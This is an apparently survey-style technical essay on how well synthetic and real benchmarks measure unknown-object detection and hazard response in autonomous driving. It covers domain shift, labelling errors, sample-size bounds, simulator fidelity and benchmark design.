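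Unfamiliar scenery can also improve a detector's benchmark result. Benchmarks usually pool the pixels of all images before ranking them by score. Suppose one image shows a familiar street with 1% unknown pixels and another of equal size shows an unfamiliar place with 40%, about the range found in RoadAnomaly21. If a detector gives every pixel in the unfamiliar image the same high score and every pixel in the familiar one the same low score, its AUROC over the two images is about 80% even though it has not located any object, because nearly all the unknown pixels are in the unfamiliar image. This effect requires large objects to be more common in unfamiliar-looking images, which is possible in a set of web photographs but has not been established.

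De Jorge and colleagues kept only the types of object constant when they changed the scene. Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, kept the individual objects and their positions too, by adding random smog, colour changes and blur to the public images of Fishyscapes Static, the set of pasted objects. The table compares six detectors on the two versions. (Energy is a score that combines all the logits instead of using only the largest.)

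| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, altered | AP, original | AP, altered | FPR95, original | FPR95, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 92.4 | 70.9 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Entropy | 93.1 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 14.3 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| MaxLogit | 95.7 | 74.1 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 18.3 | 89.9 |
| Energy | 95.9 | 74.0 | 41.7 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 89.9 |
| Maximised entropy | 97.6 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 52.3 | 13.6 | 100.0 |
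| PEBAL | 99.6 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 1.5 | 97.2 |

PEBAL has the best AUROC on the original images and the worst on the altered ones. Its AP on the altered images is still the highest, so the pixels it scores highest are often on unknown objects, but much of the ordinary street now scores as high as the remaining object pixels. A team that saw only the altered images might mistake PEBAL's trouble with smog for an inability to recognise new objects.

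However, artificial smog differs from real fog. Loiseau and colleagues compared ways of predicting how well networks label real foggy scenes, and found that a standard set of artificial corruptions was a worse predictor (a correlation of 0.70) than unaltered Cityscapes images (0.78). We may therefore learn little about real weather from the size of the drop in the table.

Gao and colleagues also provide indirect evidence from real photographs. Many networks contain layers that rescale their features using a mean and a spread stored during training. The ATTA method measures how far a test image's own statistics are from the stored ones and converts the distance into a probability P that the image comes from unfamiliar surroundings. It then replaces the stored mean with

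μ = P · μ(image) + (1 − P) · μ(training)

and adjusts the spread in the same way. This step alone raised PEBAL's AP on RoadAnomaly from 45.1 to 55.8 and cut its false alarm rate from 44.6% to 37.5%. It teaches the network nothing about unknown objects, so appearance shift probably caused part of the original poor result. With a second step, which briefly retrains part of the network on each test image, AP reached 59.1 and the false alarm rate fell to 33.6%. The rate on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, whose streets look much like the training images, was only 4.5%. The remaining difference could come from harder objects or from changes in appearance that the method fails to correct.

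LiDAR benchmarks have the same problem. *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (2022) divides the differences between LiDAR datasets into three kinds: the sensor, the look of familiar objects (such as the size of cars or the state of the trees), and the mix of objects in the scene. STU differs from SemanticKITTI in its sensor and its streets. Nekrasov and colleagues measured the combined effect on an STU sequence without unknown objects. A network trained only on SemanticKITTI had a panoptic quality (PQ) of 61.9 on familiar classes in SemanticKITTI and 42.8 on the STU sequence. Training on additional recordings, most of them from another dataset with a similar sensor arrangement, raised PQ on the STU sequence to 52.7.

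They take this improvement as a sign that the gap is small, but it seems large, since PQ dropped by 19 points on ordinary things such as cars and roads, and the extra recordings recovered only about half of the loss. A single evaluation sequence is weak evidence either way, because it might be a hard one. But a detector that confuses familiar objects in STU will also raise false alarms there, which will lower its AP on unknown objects.

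Whether this is a fault in the benchmark depends on what the test is for. Cars do drive in unfamiliar towns and bad weather, so a manufacturer may want a test that includes them. A researcher who wants to know whether a detector recognises new categories needs to separate the two effects. Labels for the known classes in the same images help, because they show whether the network had already misclassified the known parts of the street. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024), which studies both kinds of shift together, gets such labels from 200 ACDC images with inpainted objects and 240 images from the synthetic dataset MUAD. The masks in RoadAnomaly and in the two sets by Chan and colleagues only separate the unknown objects from everything else.

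### Wrong labels and ignored regions

Real data need human labels, which can contain mistakes. Besides the mistakes in BDD-Anomaly, Chan and colleagues report several in Lost and Found, where children count as obstacles while other people do not. For their own two datasets, at least three people reviewed every labelled image.

Even rare labelling mistakes can badly distort a detector's score when few pixels are unknown. About 0.3% of the scored pixels in RoadObstacle21 are unknown. Suppose annotators had mistakenly marked 0.1% of the known pixels as unknown, so that a quarter of the "unknown" pixels were really road. A perfect detector would rank all the true obstacles first and reach a recall of 75% before flagging any road. To reach 95%, it would have to flag four fifths of the mislabelled pixels and, if nothing distinguishes these from other road pixels, four fifths of the rest of the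 road too. Its FPR95 would be about 80% instead of zero, and its AP about 75 instead of 100.

A network trained on SemanticKITTI produced the first draft of STU's labels. Three annotators then corrected it, spending about six hours on each scene, and checked one another's work. They also looked at what the baseline detectors had flagged, which helped them find ambiguous objects, such as utility boxes, that STU excludes from scoring. This improved the labels, but the team looked hardest where the baseline detectors had flagged something. A later detector may be penalized for flagging other ambiguous objects that the team did not exclude.

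Synthetic data avoid only some of these errors. The outline of a pasted or rendered object is exact, but if the street is a real recording, somebody still had to label the rest of the scene.

Teams also leave difficult regions out of the score. In RoadAnomaly21, annotators exclude street lights, mountains and ambiguous areas. In RoadObstacle21 and Lost and Found, only the road and the obstacles on it count, about 39% and 15% of all pixels respectively, so false detections elsewhere, such as on shop windows, don't lower a detector's score. Shoeb and colleagues point out that a car would need another network to find the road first.

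They also object to RoadObstacle21's rule of deleting predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels before counting objects. The rule ignores small scattered false alarms and can hide the advantage of a method that finds small debris. STU also excludes small objects, in its case those with fewer than five LiDAR points.

### How many objects are enough?

Suppose a detector finds all 60 of the unknown objects in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the objects are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. A perfect score on 60 objects therefore still allows a miss rate of almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. For n objects the upper bound is

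1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n when n is large. To bring it down to 1%, a detector has to find 299 independent objects without a miss.

The next table applies the formula to the main real test sets. It gives two bounds, one counting each type of object as an independent trial and the other counting each scene or sequence. Both assume that the detector misses nothing.

| Test set | Object types | Bound from types | Scenes or sequences | Bound from scenes or sequences |
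|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 26 | 10.9% | 100 | 3.0% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 31 | 9.2% | 8 | 31.2% |
| Lost and Found, without known classes | 7 | 34.8% | 12 | 22.1% |
| SOS | 13 | 20.6% | 20 | 13.9% |
| BDD-Anomaly | 3 | 63.2% | 810 | 0.4% |
| PANIC | 58 | 5.0% | – | – |
| STU, test set | – | – | 51 | 5.7% |

Which column to use depends on the claim. BDD-Anomaly can measure fairly precisely how often a detector misses bicycles and other held-out vehicles on American streets, but it provides almost no evidence about other kinds of object. Counting by type is also somewhat too strict, because it treats two different crates as a single trial.

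Counting every labelled region is far too generous. The filtered Lost and Found set has 1,709 of them, which would give a bound of 0.2% instead of 34.8%. Most of these regions are repeated views of the same few objects. If each of n objects appears in m frames, and the results for two frames of the same object have a correlation ρ, the frames are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 60 objects, 20 frames of each and an assumed correlation of 0.8, the 1,200 frames are worth about 74.

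Published counts can overstate how many separate objects a benchmark contains. Mosco and colleagues list 1,965 unknown objects for STU, but according to Nekrasov and colleagues, no sequence has more than nine. The 51 test sequences can therefore contain at most 459 separate objects, so the larger number presumably counts some objects many times.

Small samples also make it hard to say which of two detectors is better. Only the objects that one finds and the other misses help to distinguish them. If the detectors are equally good, each of these objects is equally likely to favour either one. Even if they all favour the same detector, there must be at least six of them for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level (2 × 0.5⁶ = 3.1%). On RoadObstacle21, finding six more of the 31 object types raises recall by 19 percentage points.

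All these calculations assume that the objects are a random sample of what lies on roads, but no team claims that they are. The selection effects described earlier add error beyond the random error. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot be used to certify that a system is fit for the road, and that the data are "still not even close to sufficient" to represent every type of anomaly.

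### Have newer datasets answered the complaints?

In 2025, Shoeb and colleagues wrote that the available benchmarks had become saturated and that the street scenes in them were too simple, mainly because scenes have to be recorded safely. They asked for benchmarks with moving and partly hidden objects, video, several kinds of sensor including radar, and labels for the known classes.

Only some scores are "saturated". In the survey, RbA has an AP of 95.1 on RoadObstacle21, but its average F1 for whole objects is 57.4, and the best average F1 of any method is 78.4. On the filtered Lost and Found set, the method with the highest AP (85.1) has an average F1 of 44.4. RoadAnomaly leaves less room for improvement, as *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists a best AP of 95.2. But RoadAnomaly has only 60 images. Even if each image showed a different object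 and the detector found them all, the upper bound of 4.9% on its miss rate would still apply.

STU partly meets the request with real LiDAR data and video from eight cameras. But it has no radar, and its scenes with unknown objects put all known classes under a single label. Its staged sequences were also subject to the safety rules that Shoeb and colleagues blame for simple scenes. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues still considered real datasets too small or too limited. They mention ComsAmy, which covers more kinds of scene and weather than earlier datasets but has only 468 images.

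WayPOP meets more of the request, but it uses synthetic objects that stand still. The SOS recordings of moving objects have no labels. Shoeb and colleagues suggest having a strong network label the known classes to save labour, but warn that this would favour similar networks when they are tested.

### What each kind of data can establish

Tests with real objects are much better at disproving a claim than at confirming one. Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair on the road that their network labelled as a vehicle with high confidence. This one case is enough to refute the claim that the network always recognises unknown objects as unknown. The chair was real, so rendering cannot explain the error, though the unfamiliar sensor may have contributed. Real objects are also needed to find out whether outlier training has taught a detector more than how to spot the traces left by inserting objects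 into a scene.

Synthetic data are better for finding causes. Gao and colleagues could attribute the drop in their test to appearance because nothing else had changed, whereas it would be very hard to film the same objects in the same street with and without smog. Synthetic datasets also contain more objects, which helps provided that the way the objects are inserted doesn't favour one detector.

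Manufacturers cannot use the synthetic or real data collected so far to estimate how often a car would miss an unknown object per thousand kilometres. They would need a count of the unknown objects that cars meet in ordinary traffic, and the best-documented attempt to get one, STU's, produced two sequences. If each sequence contained one object and a detector found both, its miss rate on such objects could still be as high as 78%.

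## Do simulated hazards show how a whole driving system would behave on the road?

A car can drive safely with a detector that misses an unknown object in most frames of a video, as long as the detector finds the object early enough for the car to stop. At speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 50 km/h, with a delay of t = 0.5 s before it brakes at a = 6 m/s², needs about 23 m to stop. A system that first detects a crate at 25 m stops just in time, while one that first detects it at 20 m hits it at about 22 km/h. Yet the two systems may have nearly the same average score over all frames. The outcome also depends on the planning software, which may not act on a correct detection or may steer around an object that the perception model misclassified.

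Closed-loop tests directly measure whether each run ends in a collision, a safe stop or a safe pass, because the system's braking and steering change what its sensors record next. In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded data, and its decisions don't affect the next frame.

Real closed-loop tests with novel hazards are rare because the team has to let an automated car approach an object without knowing how the car will respond, and a failed test is a crash. A closed track protects other people, but it has no ordinary traffic, and the team can test only as many objects as it can bring there.

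Researchers therefore use simulators, which differ in what responds to the car. *Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The simplest only renders a recorded scene from new viewpoints. The second lets the tested car move freely while the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths, so they may hit the tested car if it stops for an obstacle. In the third, the other vehicles react to the tested car. CARLA can simulate these reactions, but AnoVox and StreetHazards use it only to produce fixed test data.

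### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same route

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario of the kind the tested models trained on. The other has the same location, traffic and destination but differs in one way, such as having an animal instead of a pedestrian or an unfamiliar obstacle instead of the usual roadworks. The changes cover 17 new scenario types, and the rules forbid training on them.

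The team tested seven learned driving models, each with three random seeds. The table gives the share of routes that each completed successfully. The last row shows the result for a hand-written program with access to the simulator's internal data, which the team used to check that the routes can be completed.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes (%) | Unfamiliar routes (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
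| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| Hand-written program | Simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

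The team highlights an average relative drop of 22.8% across the seven learned models. The models' mean success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63.0% to 48.0%. With 100 unfamiliar routes, each success rate has a standard error of about five points, which is too large to reliably rank the best four models, which scored between 55.0% and 61.1%.

Some of the drop may come from harder manoeuvres. On one kind of unfamiliar route, both lanes are blocked and the car has to stop and wait, which it rarely had to do in training. The hand-written program's success shows that the routes can be driven, but the team had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

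PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, although it receives the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of images. Neither poor rendering nor missed detections can therefore explain its result. When the team removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0. (This score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's Driving Score, which deducts points for collisions and other infractions.) PlanT had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for anything that blocks the lane.

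The unfamiliar obstacles the car had to steer around are the closest match to the unknown objects in perception benchmarks. On routes with these obstacles, the same combined score was 11.4 for HiP-AD, 11.7 for PlanT, 11.9 for SimLingo and 22.8 for TransFuser++. Many of the obstacles were large and clearly visible to both camera and LiDAR. PlanT did no better than the two camera models, which suggests that better perception alone would not have solved the problem.

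In individual runs, too, correct recognition did not always go with a correct response. On a fully blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly perceived a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed. In other runs it misjudged which way a parked car was facing and still avoided it. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD took animals with visible, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, for pedestrians, so the car was more likely to respond correctly to them than to pigs or crocodiles. A perception benchmark would count a deer taken for a pedestrian as a misclassified unknown object, even though the mistake made the car brake.

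### Would a system that fails in simulation also fail on the road?

Gerstenecker and colleagues concede that robustness in CARLA is not enough for robustness on real roads, but they argue that it is "a necessary prerequisite". Strictly, that means every system that fails in CARLA would also fail on the road. But a system trained on real images can fail in a simulator because of rendering it would never encounter on the road.

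Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured how much rendering affects perception. They used NeuRAD, which fits a neural model to a recorded drive and can render the scene from other viewpoints. They withheld some nuScenes images from NeuRAD, had it render the same views, and ran perception networks on both the photographs and the renderings. Both showed the same objects and street from the same viewpoint, so any difference in the networks' output must come from the reconstruction.

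All the networks did worse on the renderings. FCOS3D, a detector of ordinary road users, lost more than half of its mean average precision, while BEVFormer lost the least of the three detectors tested. Most of the loss came from missed objects and false detections rather than badly placed boxes. A network that maps lane dividers and road edges lost less than the detectors, probably because NeuRAD reproduces static scenery better than moving objects. A detector that works well on real images could therefore fall short of a strict pass mark on the renderings.

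The test conditions were also favourable. The viewpoints lay between recorded ones, and Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain. In a closed-loop test, a car that swerves around an obstacle leaves the recorded path. Hu and colleagues explain that the renderings then get much worse, because sides of vehicles come into view that the original drive never recorded. The images may therefore be least reliable when the car reacts to the hazard.

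One remedy is to train the perception model on rendered images as well. This raised mean AP on the renderings by 74% for FCOS3D and by 46% for PETR, the third detector, but slightly reduced performance on real images. A manufacturer that adapts its model to the simulator must also put the adapted model in its cars, or the test will apply to different software from what the cars run. Adaptation could also teach a model to overlook small irregularities, and debris may look like one.

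Lindström and colleagues also found that FID, the image measure used for WayPOP, was a strong indicator of how much performance changed between real and rendered images. This partly supports using FID to compare versions of a simulator. But their objects were all familiar, so the result does not show whether an unknown object would have the same anomaly score in a photograph and its reconstruction.

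A loss in perception may not change how the car drives. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports testing LTF on real and rendered views, though this planner was trained only on real data. LTF labelled the surroundings less accurately in the rendered views, but this did not appear to impair the cues it needed for planning. That is plausible for roads and cars, which are large and familiar, but a small unknown obstacle might disappear in the rendering, leaving the planner with no reason to brake.

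*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares simulation with real driving more directly. It turns a recorded drive into a CARLA scene and renders the camera view in two ways, with CARLA's own graphics and with Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small coloured blobs fitted to real images. A camera-based driving model behaved more like it had in real reference runs when it was given the splatted images than when it was given CARLA's. This is evidence that rendering affects how a whole system behaves, but it comes from one urban scenario and one driving model.

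*FlowSim* (2026) proposes simulating the internal representation that a driving system would compute from its sensors, without generating images. This removes rendering errors, but it seems poorly suited to unknown objects. To insert a sofa, the simulator would have to reproduce how the system represents a sofa, which is what the test is supposed to reveal.

Success in simulation is therefore not strictly necessary for success on the road. But the objection about rendering is weaker against Fail2Drive itself. Most of its models were trained in CARLA, so CARLA's graphics aren't new to them, and both routes in a pair use the same graphics. PlanT's failures don't involve graphics.

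A stronger objection is that CARLA uses a small set of obstacles, so a model can do well in training by reacting to cones and warning signs. Real recordings contain more variety, and the same model design might learn a more general rule from them. A failure on Fail2Drive is therefore a reason for caution about a way of building driving models, but it does not predict how a particular car would behave.

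A simulated test can still be useful if some good systems fail it. Suppose that 40 of 100 systems would handle novel hazards badly on the road, and that the test fails 36 of those 40 but also 15 of the 60 good ones. A system that fails the test then has a 71% chance (36 of 51) of being bad, and a system that passes has an 8% chance (4 of 49). These numbers are invented, and no published test has measured the real ones.

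### Edited photographs and stated decisions

*CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests driving decisions without a simulator. It starts from 29 recorded driving scenes. An image generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image-Preview, adds one of 50 types of obstacle to the road 15 to 35 m ahead, under instructions to leave everything else unchanged. The model under test receives the edited image, the car's recent motion and a navigation command. It chooses one action for speed, such as "slow down", and one for steering, such as "nudge left".

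The obstacles fall into five groups by the response they require: living things, solid objects, road hazards, full blockages and harmless distractions. Some look alike but require different actions. For example, the car should slow down and steer around a pothole but can drive over a dark stain. Three people listed the acceptable actions for each image, and their lists agreed exactly for 78.5% of the images. Each of the 1,768 images also has a second version without the surrounding vehicles, which makes 3,536 samples. Because the obstacle appears in both versions, comparing them shows whether a model relies on cues from other traffic, but not how it would have acted without the obstacle.

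Training on ordinary driving made one small model worse at these decisions. Its accuracy rose from 12.4% to 58.3% on ordinary scenes but fell from 50.3% to 32.4% on CoLT-Drive. Testing only on everyday recordings can therefore miss a decline on unusual ones.

Five people rated the realism of 250 of the edited images and 75 real photographs of unusual situations, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the edited images averaged 4.31 and the real ones 4.58. The confidence intervals do not overlap, and Tang and colleagues do not claim that the two are indistinguishable.

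Even if human raters scored both kinds of image equally, a model might respond to them differently. It may react to insertion artifacts that people do not notice, and it may ignore an odd shadow that bothers them. The generator also worked mostly without a mask to protect the rest of the photograph, so it may have left traces of editing outside the obstacle.

The harmless distractions went through the same generator as the hazards, so they could reveal a model that reacts to editing alone. But slowing down and staying in the lane is an acceptable response to many of them. The team's model, which chose "slow down" in about 85% of all samples, scored 83.7% on the distractions. The control would be stricter if it accepted only an unchanged speed.

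Comparing models on real photographs is more informative than the ratings. Tang and colleagues ran the same models on the 75 real photographs and on 75 edited images with the same mix of categories. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.93, and 70 of 78 pairs of models ranked in the same order on both. The next table compares four versions of the small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on the full benchmark and on the real photographs.

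| Version of the model | CoLT-Drive: accuracy (%) | Real photographs: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' method | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| Blend of original and fine-tuned | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| Original | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary driving | 32.4 | 30.7 |

Both the ranking of the models and their scores are almost the same in the two tests, which is rare among comparisons of synthetic and real tests. But the real test has only 75 photographs, so each of its results has a standard error of more than five points. The models also received motion and navigation data in the full benchmark but only the image in the test on real photographs, so the effects of the image type and the extra data may have cancelled each other out.

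Models that struggle with the answer format probably account for some of the high rank correlation. On the edited images, one model gave no valid answer in about 96% of cases, and another gave none in 28%. Such models would rank low on any set of images, realistic or not. The real photographs come from an internal collection that the team cannot release, so others cannot repeat the check.

CoLT-Drive also measures only the first decision. Tang and colleagues warn that accuracy on the benchmark does not measure closed-loop safety. A model that outputs "slow down" might still brake too gently or fail to detect the obstacle again in the next frame.

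### Recorded rare events

Recorded drives avoid the problem of rendering, but the scene cannot react to the model. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years with six cameras. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. Most of these are unusual situations involving familiar kinds of object, so the set only partly overlaps with a test of unknown objects.

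An open-loop test usually measures how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took. This penalises a model for passing an obstacle on the left when the driver passed it safely on the right. Wagner and colleagues instead compare the plan with reference paths for several possible manoeuvres, including bad ones such as a crash, and score it according to the manoeuvre it matches.

They checked this score against closed-loop driving in CARLA, with scenarios driven by SimLingo, because they could not replay real hazards in a closed loop. The correlation with the closed-loop Driving Score was 0.59 for their score and −0.45 for the distance from the reference path (negative because a larger distance is worse). Their score therefore accounts for more of the variance in closed-loop results than the distance does, about 35% compared with 20%, but leaves most of it unexplained. One model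 drove all the scenarios, so the check does not show how well the score would rank different models.

The recordings also give a reason to doubt tests that rely on a model's stated decisions. Wagner and colleagues compared the actions models described in their written reasoning with the paths they then planned. In one example, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed and it would slow down and steer left, but its planned path continued straight at the same speed. At least one planned action differed from the stated one in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. When they differed, the stated action was usually better.

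Both studies tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. On CoLT-Drive, it chose an acceptable action for 99.7% of the living things in the images with surrounding traffic. On KITScenes LongTail, its planned path matched all of its stated actions in only 15.9% of scenarios. The two figures come from different scenes, and a scenario fails the second measure if there is a single mismatch. Even so, a high score for choosing the right action in words may overstate how well the car would drive.

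Recorded events can also be used to train a driving model before a closed-loop test. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, generated the missing side and rear views for front-camera recordings of rare events, some of them from Waymo's end-to-end dataset, another large collection of recorded drives. They then trained Alpamayo R1, an earlier version of the NVIDIA model, and tested it in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator.

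The collision rate in rare events was 58.8% for the original model and 11.1% after further training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives. Adding NVIDIA recordings of unusual events brought it to zero, whether the extra camera views were real or generated. With Waymo's recordings added as well, it was 5.6%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 18 test events, so 5.6% would be a single collision, which is too few to tell whether Waymo's data helped or hurt. Even no collisions in 18 independent events would be compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. Generated views seem to be useful training data here too, but the test took place in simulation.

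### Six real clips in a synthetic video test

Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026), in *SENSE-VAD*, tried to check transfer by including real video in a test made mostly of clips from the CARLA simulator. The benchmark covers events that are unusual because of how people behave towards one another, such as a child running away from a guardian, as well as some objects dropped near the road. The team filmed six real clips from a moving car or motorcycle, four with staged anomalies and two with normal driving.

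The best of the 11 detectors had an AUROC of 57.2%, and seven scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Nguyen and colleagues note that every score covers both synthetic and real frames, but they report no separate result for the real clips. The test therefore does not show whether performance carries over from simulation to real video.

How well a detector separates real anomalies from real normal driving also barely affects the combined score. AUROC compares every anomalous frame with every normal one. The test set has 44 anomalous clips, four of them real, and 16 normal clips, two of them real. If all clips were equally long, only (4/44) × (2/16), or about 1.1%, of the comparisons would be between two real frames. Getting all of these wrong instead of right would lower a detector's AUROC by only about one point. About 19% of the comparisons would pair a real frame with a simulated one,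 and a detector could get many of those right or wrong just by giving real video higher scores. Reporting the six real clips separately would avoid mixing real and simulated frames, but two normal clips are too few to estimate how often a detector would raise false alarms in real traffic.

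## How can a benchmark be designed so that its scores carry over to real objects?

An inserted object always differs from a real one, but designers of a synthetic benchmark can measure how strongly detectors react to the difference and use a few real objects to correct for part of it. Fishyscapes probably does this more thoroughly than any other existing benchmark, although its checks have gaps.

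### Familiar objects inserted in the same way

A detector that flags an inserted sofa may be reacting to the sofa or to the insertion. A team can check which by inserting cars with the same method and comparing how often the detector flags them with how often it flags cars in the original recording.

The inserted cars have to go through every step that the unknown objects do, unlike the familiar objects in Fishyscapes, and they should come from the same kind of source. For example, a team that renders 3D guitars should also render 3D cars and place them by the same rules. The real cars should match the inserted ones in size, distance and how much of them is hidden, because a detector may flag small, distant cars more often whether they are real or inserted.

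Take a detector with these invented results:

| Objects | Share flagged as unknown |
|---|---|
| Inserted unknown objects | 80% |
| Inserted cars | 30% |
| Real cars | 5% |

The 5% could result from the choice of threshold. Kösel and colleagues, for example, suggest a threshold that accepts about 95% of known objects as known and so rejects about 5%.

The detector flags an inserted car six times as often as a real one, so if the cars are well matched, it is responding to insertion. It also responds to the type of object, because it flags inserted unknowns far more often than inserted cars. A detector that responded only to the marks of insertion would flag both at the same rate.

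It is tempting to subtract the 25 extra points for cars from the 80% and conclude that the detector would find 55% of real unknowns. But insertion can add a detection only where the detector would otherwise have missed the object. That applies to 95% of the cars and to a much smaller share of the unknown objects. If insertion gives away the same share a of otherwise unflagged objects in both groups, the cars imply

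a = (0.30 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.26

and the detection rate n for real unknowns is

n = (0.80 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.73

Another reasonable assumption, that insertion raises every object's anomaly score by the same amount, gives a much lower rate. If the scores of cars and of unknown objects also follow normal distributions with equal spread, raising the share of flagged cars from 5% to 30% takes a shift of 1.12 standard deviations. Removing that shift from the unknown objects' scores lowers the share flagged from 80% to 39%, because many of these objects scored only just above the threshold.

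| Assumption about insertion | Implied detection rate for real unknowns |
|---|---|
| It affects cars but not unknown objects | 80% |
| It gives away the same share of otherwise unflagged objects | 73% |
| It adds the same number of percentage points to both rates | 55% |
| It raises every anomaly score equally | 39% |

The true rate could even be above 80% if the insertion method mutes the colours of unknown objects and makes them harder to see. The control therefore shows that the score is suspect, but not what the correct score is. The control result is also imprecise, since with 100 inserted cars the 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points.

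A team can avoid some of this by ranking inserted unknowns only against inserted familiar objects. On that comparison, a detector that responds only to signs of insertion has an AUROC of 50%. The team should also use several familiar classes, because a network trained on many thousands of cars may easily recognise a badly pasted car but still flag a badly pasted bicycle.

### Realism in steps

A team can publish cruder versions of its scenes alongside the most realistic ones and score every detector on each version. The objects and their positions stay fixed, so a change in score must come from the way the team inserted them. WayPOP's ablation did this for two detectors, and their ranking changed between versions. The team should also make the same versions for the inserted cars.

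A score that stops changing as the synthetic objects become more realistic is encouraging. But every synthetic version may lack the same feature, such as a proper shadow, so the series should end with a test on real objects.

Loiseau and colleagues ran such a comparison for changes in weather and place, without unknown objects. They measured how well 40 networks' accuracy on generated scenes predicted their accuracy on real ones. Replacing their usual generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the larger SDXL raised the correlation between the two from 0.71 to 0.93 for Indian streets and from 0.77 to 0.89 for fog. For snow, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82. The team could find this out only because it had real scenes of each kind.

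Loiseau and colleagues' results for fog also suggest caution about using image statistics to measure realism. Scenes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a lower FID (163.3) than those from a physics-based fog simulator (182.8), meaning they were closer to the real images by that measure. But the simulator predicted real results better, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.77. Loiseau and colleagues note that differences in street layout inflate FID, and prefer to compare the networks' performance directly.

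Each step does not need many images. In the same experiments, about 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation. A test of unknown objects may need more, because the objects vary as well as the scenes.

### The same scene without the object

A detector sometimes flags the pixels of an inserted object for reasons unrelated to the object, so the benchmark should also run it on the same scene without the object. If the detector flags a dark patch of road before a crate is added there, the benchmark should not credit it with finding the crate. Comparing the two sets of anomaly scores also exposes changes that the editing made elsewhere, because scores outside the object should be nearly the same in both images.

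This check matters most for generated edits. Loiseau and colleagues, for example, say in their main text that their final denoising step applies to the whole picture, but in their appendix that it applies only to the edited area, so a reader cannot tell how much of the street it altered. The clean image in each pair should go through the same final step and the same image compression, or the pair will differ in more than the object.

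Pairing also makes comparisons more precise. If the scores for the two versions of a scene have a correlation ρ and equal variance σ², the mean difference over n scenes has a variance of

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.9, the team needs only a tenth as many scenes as it would with unrelated clean and edited ones.

Fail2Drive applies the idea to whole driving systems, with a familiar and an unfamiliar version of each route. WayPOP could do the same, since Mohan and colleagues built it from the validation drives of a public Waymo dataset. But when the originals are public, an entrant could subtract the original from the test image to find the inserted object. Fishyscapes used artificial fog to make this harder. A test server that never releases the edited images would prevent it more reliably.

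### Training outliers that differ from the test objects

Synthetic tests often use the same object categories and pasting method as outlier training, so a good score may reflect that overlap. Benchmark designers can ask every entrant to declare which outliers they trained on and how they inserted them, then report scores on the shared categories separately.

Separating the insertion methods matters as much as separating the categories. A team could train one copy of a detector on pasted outliers and another on rendered ones, then test both copies on both kinds. If each copy does best on the kind it was trained on, the detector has learned something about the insertion method. De Jorge and colleagues tried half of this design. They trained detectors on pasted and inpainted outliers, and those trained on inpainted outliers did slightly better even on pasted ones.

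In their nuScenes test, Kösel and colleagues trained on distorted known objects and tested on rare classes in unedited scans. They shrank each axis of the training objects to between 10% and 50% of its size, with a probability of 80%, or stretched it to between 150% and 300%. Because the test scans are unedited, a detector can't improve its score by recognising these distortions.

As a smaller precaution, Blum and colleagues gave the public validation set of Fishyscapes Static different objects from the hidden test set, so that developers could not learn the test objects from a few examples. They also marked in their results which methods needed retraining or examples of unknown objects.

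None of this guarantees novelty, since closely related categories can remain and designers have to trust what developers declare.

### Hidden and renewed tests

Most hidden tests keep only the labels secret. For example, entrants to OoDIS, a benchmark for outlining individual unknown objects, upload their results to a server, according to its instructions, *Submit Your Method*. They need the test images to produce those results, so they can study the objects even without the labels.

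Fishyscapes required entrants to submit their detectors as executable programs, which Blum and colleagues ran on images that the entrants never received. They could also run the stored programs on every later edition of Fishyscapes Web, so a detector could be tested on objects that had not yet appeared online when its developers submitted it. The other Fishyscapes datasets stayed fixed, so methods from different years could still be compared.

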